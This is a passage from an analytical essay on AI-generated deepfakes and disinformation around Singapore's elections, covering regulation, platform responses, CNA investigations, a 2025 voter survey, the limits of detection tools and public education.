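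Six services in Singapore, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, already come under a code on harmful content. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which gives priority to protecting children, assesses how well they comply in its *Online Safety Assessment Report 2025*. Another code, under the Online Criminal Harms Act, took effect on 31 July 2026 and targets malicious accounts and activities. Chee (2026) reports in *Social media platforms must verify advertisers’ identities under new Singapore code* that the new rules require Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to verify advertisers' identities and block unlicensed financial advertisements by 31 January 2027, with fines of up to S$1 million. So the government is willing to set platforms firm deadlines to combat scams. Checking an advertiser's identity is also easier than deciding which of millions of videos need an AI label, which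 may partly explain why the government treats scams differently.

The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, which took effect on 29 June 2026, comes closer to a duty of care. It set up an Online Safety Commission that takes reports directly from victims of online harm, including deepfakes, so they don't have to rely on the platform. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) also describes legal advice, legal clinics and help finding out who was responsible. These measures help the person whose face or voice was misused. Soon and Quek's duty would also protect viewers who might believe the fake, which in an election means voters.

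### The videos of 2026

Several CNA investigations in 2026 suggest how platforms behave without a labelling code. The first covered nearly 300 Chinese-language AI videos from more than 30 YouTube channels. Seven in ten attacked Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, according to the South China Morning Post, often with invented stories about threats to his leadership. The videos drew millions of views, though experts thought some of the views might have come from bots. Malay Mail (2026) reported in February that some of the channels had disappeared but new videos kept appearing.

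*AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (CNA, July 2026) describes a network of at least 30 TikTok accounts that had posted more than 550 videos since October 2025. Women created or altered with AI presented nearly all of them. Almost nine in ten videos made false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia, and together they had over 3 million views. In one, the presenter claimed that Singapore's foreign minister, on a trip that never took place, had pleaded with China and Indonesia not to open a shipping route that would bypass the country's port.

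TikTok closed two sample accounts after CNA sent it information, according to Thairath Online's *Warning! Network Using AI-Generated Beautiful Women Spreads Fake News Targeting Multiple Countries* (2026). By then the network had been posting for about nine months. TikTok said the accounts had broken its rules on deceptive behaviour, which cover manipulative operations, impersonation and spam. Those rules fit the case better than a labelling rule would. Accurately labelling the presenter as artificial would not have told viewers that the story about the foreign minister was false. The accounts also reused scripts and voices to make one producer look like many independent speakers, which a label on each video would not have revealed.

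Two weeks later, CNA's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* (2026) reported on clips that used the likeness of Alibaba's founder and mixed praise of Singapore with falsehoods. The clips had more than a million views. A label would have been more useful here, because the clips relied on the authority of a real businessman who had not said those things.

Platforms can act on a single post when somebody points it out. In September TikTok removed AI-generated images of Singaporeans missing after floods in Nepal (Sun, 2026, *TikTok removes AI images of Singaporeans missing in Nepal floods*). A network that publishes hundreds of videos is harder to stop this way, and the cases CNA found suggest that platforms still depend a good deal on journalists to find such networks.

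In November 2026, TikTok launched a likeness detection tool that lets politicians and users with many followers find and report AI content that uses their image without consent, according to CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). Unlike ELIONA, the tool is available outside the election period, so it could help a minister whose face appears in a fake months before the Writ. A first-time candidate with few followers might not qualify. The tool also relies on the person shown to object, as ELIONA does, so it does not protect against a wholly invented presenter.

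## Whether voters can recognise deepfakes, and what the 2025 election showed

Voters have to judge for themselves the deepfakes that the law and the platforms don't stop. After the 2025 election, Soon, Natalie Pang and Samantha Quek ran a survey that covered how voters cope with this. Pang heads the NUS department where Soon is deputy head.

IPS Social Lab surveyed 2,071 citizens online between 5 and 20 May 2025. Participants had to be eligible to vote, live in Singapore and read English, Mandarin or Malay. The lab set quotas for age, gender and race, and the researchers weighted the answers to match national population figures, though weighting cannot fully correct for the limits of an online sample. A third of the participants were 60 or over, but only about 6% were 70 or over. The "seniors" in the results are therefore mostly people in their sixties who were willing to complete an 18-minute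 online questionnaire.

### What voters reported

Most participants (64.3%) said they had rarely or never come across AI-manipulated content during the election, while 35.8% had seen it at least sometimes. Soon and colleagues treat this as a low figure, but a third of the nearly 2.4 million people who cast valid votes is still a large number. The question also covered AI content of every kind, so a voter who had seen many obvious memes could answer "often" without having seen anything deceptive.

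The researchers then asked how far people agreed with eight statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement, in brief | Agreed | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about large-scale disinformation campaigns | 65.4% | 3.67 |
| Worried about AI manipulating public opinion | 63.4% | 3.65 |
| Confident of telling AI-manipulated content apart | 53.4% | 3.53 |
| Deepfakes make it hard to trust what is true online | 64.3% | 3.70 |
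| Confident in the government to protect elections | 70.2% | 3.83 |
| Confident in state regulation to do so | 66.9% | 3.80 |
| Confident in technology companies to prevent misuse | 57.9% | 3.61 |
| Confident in website publishers to prevent misuse | 58.7% | 3.70 |

Majorities agreed with both the alarming and the reassuring statements, and all eight means fall within a third of a point of one another. Some of this agreement may reflect a general tendency to agree with survey statements. The differences between statements are more informative than the levels of agreement, and the clearest is the government's 12-point lead over technology companies.

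Even that lead may be too large. In the survey, 66.9% of participants said they had voted for the ruling People's Action Party (PAP), which Soon and colleagues describe as close to its actual 65.6%. But the official figure is a share of valid votes, while theirs is a share of everyone surveyed, including the 17% who reported voting for neither side. Among participants who named a side, 81% said they had voted for the PAP. Only 15.8% of all participants said they had voted for the opposition, which won about a third of the vote. Opposition voters either stayed out of the survey or did not disclose their vote. If they stayed out, and they trust the government less than PAP voters do, 70.2% overstates the country's confidence.

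### Trust rose anyway

Soon and colleagues found that voters trusted their sources of election news more in 2025 than in 2020, the opposite of what one might expect if deepfakes erode trust. On a five-point scale, trust in Singapore's radio stations and their websites rose from 3.20 to 3.62, and trust in its television stations rose from 3.29 to 3.51. Trust also rose in every other source that appeared in both surveys.

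These results can be consistent with the finding that 64.3% find it hard to know what is true online, because that statement was about the internet in general, while the trust questions named particular sources. A voter who no longer believes a strange clip may rely more on a familiar broadcaster. Teo (2025), in *Remarks By Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Press Club Awards 2025*, cited the Reuters Digital News Report, in which 75% of Singaporeans trusted The Straits Times and 74% trusted CNA, compared with a global average of about 40% for trust in the media.

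A retreat to familiar news outlets cannot fully explain the rise in trust, however, because trust in messages from friends and family also rose, and unchecked clips can spread easily through them. The 2020 election also took place during the pandemic, which may have affected trust for reasons unrelated to AI. The two surveys, taken five years apart, rule out the claim that more deepfakes necessarily lead to a visible collapse in trust, but they cannot show how much people would have trusted the news if deepfakes didn't exist.

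### 73 videos and no known order

CNA's journalists counted AI videos directly instead of asking voters to remember them. The Week's *Surge in AI-generated political videos ahead of Singapore general elections* (2025), which carried a news agency's account of the investigation, reports that they found 73 AI-generated videos about the election posted between 15 and 19 April, the first five days after the Writ, compared with 64 in the whole month before. The rate rose from about two a day to nearly 15. All of the videos were on TikTok.

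Few of them looked like serious attempts to deceive. Some showed politicians in football kit, imperial robes or a Wonder Woman costume. The most widely circulated, with more than 70,000 plays, paired an AI-generated portrait of Prime Minister Lawrence Wong with a voiceover in Thai, a language few Singaporean voters speak. Its caption correctly stated that Parliament had been dissolved.

CNA judged that up to 11 of the 73 might break the new law because they contained generated or manipulated images of prospective candidates. Wong appeared in seven of these. The number rises to 27 with the inclusion of videos that combined genuine footage of prospective candidates with AI avatars or voiceovers. Some may still be lawful, since the law allows a costume that nobody would take for real.

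MDDI told CNA that it would notify the public if there were any issues, but no public notice of an ELIONA order over a deepfake seems to have followed. The list of releases from the Elections Department (2025) up to late June contains one statement about taking down content, dated 25 April, on foreign election advertising. Marketing-Interactive, a trade publication, reported that the Infocomm Media Development Authority, acting for the Returning Officer, had ordered Meta to block several Facebook posts by foreigners. One was by the treasurer of a Malaysian Islamist party, who had expressed support for a candidate. The orders were corrective directions, but they enforced the older rule against foreigners campaigning.

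The silence is good evidence, though not proof, that no deepfake order was issued. Platforms can also remove content under their own rules, without an order. When He Ting Ru asked about fake accounts during the election, MDDI (2025) replied that it had made no removal requests about them. It said it had worked with Meta on an investigation, after which Meta acted against accounts that broke its guidelines. A platform could have acted against a deepfake in a similar way without any public notice.

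If nobody issued an order, the 11 videos may have been too silly to break the law. Or perhaps no candidate complained, since a politician dressed as an emperor in a friendly meme has little reason to. We therefore can't infer how many videos were unlawful from the lack of orders.

### Why so few voters noticed AI content

Soon and colleagues suggest that only a third of voters reported AI content because there was little abuse, because ELIONA deterred it, or because voters failed to recognise AI content. They also say that most of the videos were on TikTok, so people who didn't use it were less likely to see them.

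The survey data cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because people can report only the AI content they noticed. Suppose half of all voters saw AI content and 70% of those recognised it. About 35% of voters would then report seeing it. If 90% saw it but only 40% of those recognised it, the figure would be 36%. Only the first electorate is fairly well protected, but the survey results would be almost identical. Any respondents who mistook genuine footage for AI would make the results even harder to interpret.

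The TikTok explanation is easier to test, since the survey also asked how people got their election news. If TikTok is the reason, daily users should report seeing much more AI content than everyone else. Soon and colleagues don't make this comparison in their section on AI content, but they did find that about a third or more of every age group used TikTok for election information at least once a day.

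Abuse may have been low because of deterrence, so the two explanations don't really conflict. The government publicised the new offence in MDDI's *Joint Advisory on Online Conduct During General Election*. But the daily number of AI videos on TikTok rose about sevenfold once the ban began. If ELIONA deterred anyone, it must have been people planning realistic fakes, and a count of silly videos would not show that effect.

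Properly testing whether the ban deterred deepfakes would require a similar election without it. Canada, which voted five days before Singapore, offers a rough contrast. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) describes a fake in which Mark Carney appeared to announce controversial car regulations. The video first appeared just before the vote and drew millions of views, but it resurfaced after Carney won, so many of those views may have come too late to affect anyone's choice. Canada is also much larger and had a different campaign, so we can infer little from one viral clip there about what Singapore's law prevented.

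Teo told the Press Club that Singaporeans had not experienced a surge in "malicious synthetic content" and that people had mostly used AI for memes, parodies and light-hearted voiceovers. As the minister behind ELIONA, she had some interest in a good result, but CNA's count supports her account. The best-supported explanation is that there was little abuse, although CNA's journalists, like the voters, could count only the fakes they recognised.

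Official statistics do not fill this gap. In July 2026 an MP asked how many reports of deepfakes impersonating public figures, businesses or government agencies the police had received in two years. The Ministry of Home Affairs' reply, *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures* (2026), states that the police do not track the number. A better survey would show voters a mix of genuine and fake clips that had circulated during the campaign, and ask which they had seen and which they had believed. Combined with the platforms' viewing figures, the answers could show separately how many voters saw the deepfakes and how many recognised them as fake.

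### Confidence and ability

Just over half of the participants in Soon's survey felt able to identify AI-manipulated content. But Teo cited a finding by the government's Cyber Security Agency that only one in four people in Singapore could distinguish deepfakes from legitimate videos.

If both figures describe the same public, many people are overconfident. Even if everyone who passed the agency's test were among the 53.4% who felt able to recognise deepfakes, more than half of that confident group would be overestimating their ability.

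The one-in-four figure is hard to interpret because Teo did not explain how many videos people judged or how many they had to get right. If the test had two videos and people had to get both right, about a quarter would pass by guessing "real" or "fake" at random. On a longer test with a lenient pass mark, one in four could mean something quite different. The figure is a reason for concern about voters' ability to recognise deepfakes, but it doesn't measure how often a deepfake fools them.

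Soon and colleagues are cautious about the confidence voters reported. They cite a 2021 experiment by Nils Köbis and colleagues, subtitled "People cannot detect deepfakes but think they can". According to their summary, participants accurately judged their own detection ability for only about three of 16 videos and were substantially overconfident about the other 13. The fakes in that experiment are at least five years old, and AI video has since become more convincing. There is little reason to expect people to do better today, unless experience has made them less confident.

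Teo's speech also gave an example of people being fooled outside a laboratory. An AI-generated video showed a journalist introducing a cable car in Malaysia, with people queuing for tickets. Some older viewers drove there and found that it did not exist. They had no political reason to believe the video, and they risked a wasted trip if it was false. A voter who sees an unflattering clip of a disliked candidate has less reason to check, since the voter loses nothing by believing it.

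### What software can add

Soon and Quek listed detection tools among the benefits of AI. MDDI (2026) told Parliament in March that it uses both commercial tools and ones developed in-house, but gave no figures for their accuracy on the fakes now in circulation. The Ministry of Home Affairs said in its July reply that identifying AI-generated content usually takes detailed forensic examination, which "may also not be conclusive".

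Even a highly accurate detection tool would give mostly false warnings if few clips were fake. If a tool that is right 95% of the time checked 1,000 campaign clips, ten of them fake, it would probably catch nine or ten of the fakes. It would also wrongly flag about 50 of the 990 genuine clips, so roughly five out of six warnings would be false. This makes automatic removal a bad idea and is a good argument for ELIONA's reliance on candidates' declarations. The tool's warnings are more reliable for a clip that a candidate has formally disowned, because such a clip is far more likely to be fake than one picked at random.

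A forensic examination that takes three days would also be too late for a clip released on the eve of the vote, when a quarter of voters may still be undecided. In Soon's survey, 10.4% of participants said they had decided how to vote on Cooling-Off Day, the day before the poll, when campaigning stops, and another 15.2% decided on polling day. Even a timely examination would be little help to an honest candidate if the result were inconclusive.

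### Teaching voters

Public education is important because voters are overconfident about spotting deepfakes and detection software is uncertain. In Working Paper 56, Soon and Quek wanted officials to explain to the public how elections use AI, what could go wrong and what the authorities were doing about it. They thought existing efforts, such as the National Library Board's talks on Zoom, probably reached too few people. They suggested reaching young voters on Telegram, Instagram and TikTok, and middle-aged and senior voters on Facebook, and using short formats such as Instagram reels.

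Before the 2025 election, TikTok added a section to its app with voting information, links to the Elections Department and advice on spotting misinformation (Marketing-Interactive, *TikTok SG launches Elections Centre ahead of GE2025*). The section is similar to the in-app election centre that Soon and Quek had proposed in August 2024.

Soon's later survey suggests that the age groups were less sharply divided. Voters under 35 used TikTok most, with 41.1% turning to it for election information at least once a day, but 35.6% of those aged 60 and over did the same, slightly more than the 32.6% of people between 35 and 59. Television was the second most used source for both older groups. A campaign that tried to reach older voters only through Facebook would miss TikTok and television, which many of them also used.

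Soon and colleagues were particularly concerned about older people's use of online discussion forums, such as Reddit and the Singaporean site HardwareZone. Forums were the third most used source among participants aged 60 and over, and 39.4% of this group visited them for election information at least daily. They also trusted forums more than younger people did. The researchers conclude that seniors need stronger digital literacy and more warning about the risks of forums.

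That conclusion is sensible as a precaution, but the evidence for it is thin. The survey measured whether older people used and trusted forums, not whether they believed more falsehoods there. An online survey also probably attracts the older people who are most active online, so forum use among all older Singaporeans may well be lower.

Private chats may deserve more attention. Among participants aged 60 and over, the most trusted source was personal communication with colleagues through social networks and messaging apps, at 62.2%, just ahead of radio and newspapers. A fake seems more credible when it comes from a colleague, and because ELIONA does not cover private messages, the recipient's own judgement matters more there than on TikTok.

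The content of lessons on spotting deepfakes matters as much as where people see them. Soon and Quek describe the Cyber Security Agency's advice, which is to assess the message, analyse the sound and picture, and authenticate the content with tools. The advice on analysing sound and picture will become outdated fastest, because each new generation of AI removes faults that people have learned to look for. Assessing the message means asking who published it and whether anyone reliable confirms it, which works equally well on a crude splice and a flawless deepfake.

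The Carney video shows why recognising a fake is not enough. It was labelled as AI-generated, debunked by fact-checkers and eventually removed, but according to DFRLab, influencers on TikTok went on repeating its claims to their followers. Checking for faulty lip movements would not have helped people who heard the story from an influencer, but learning to look up the regulation would have.

Soon and Quek's advice on platforms draws on a list of best practices for American election officials, which is weaker support than a trial with voters would be. Such a trial would need to test people on genuine videos as well as fakes. Suppose people believe 70% of genuine clips and 50% of fakes before a lesson, and 50% and 30% afterwards. They would fall for fewer fakes but be no better at telling the two apart, since the gap is still 20 points. They would only have become more suspicious, which would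 add to the liar's dividend. This is a serious risk because nearly two-thirds of voters already find it hard to know what is true online.

Before the 2025 election, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs ran a public education campaign about deepfake videos and AI-generated posts in influence operations abroad. Singapore could have cheaply tested whether the campaign's material made people better at telling real clips from fake ones or just more doubtful, by showing it to a random half of a survey panel and then testing everyone on a mix of both.
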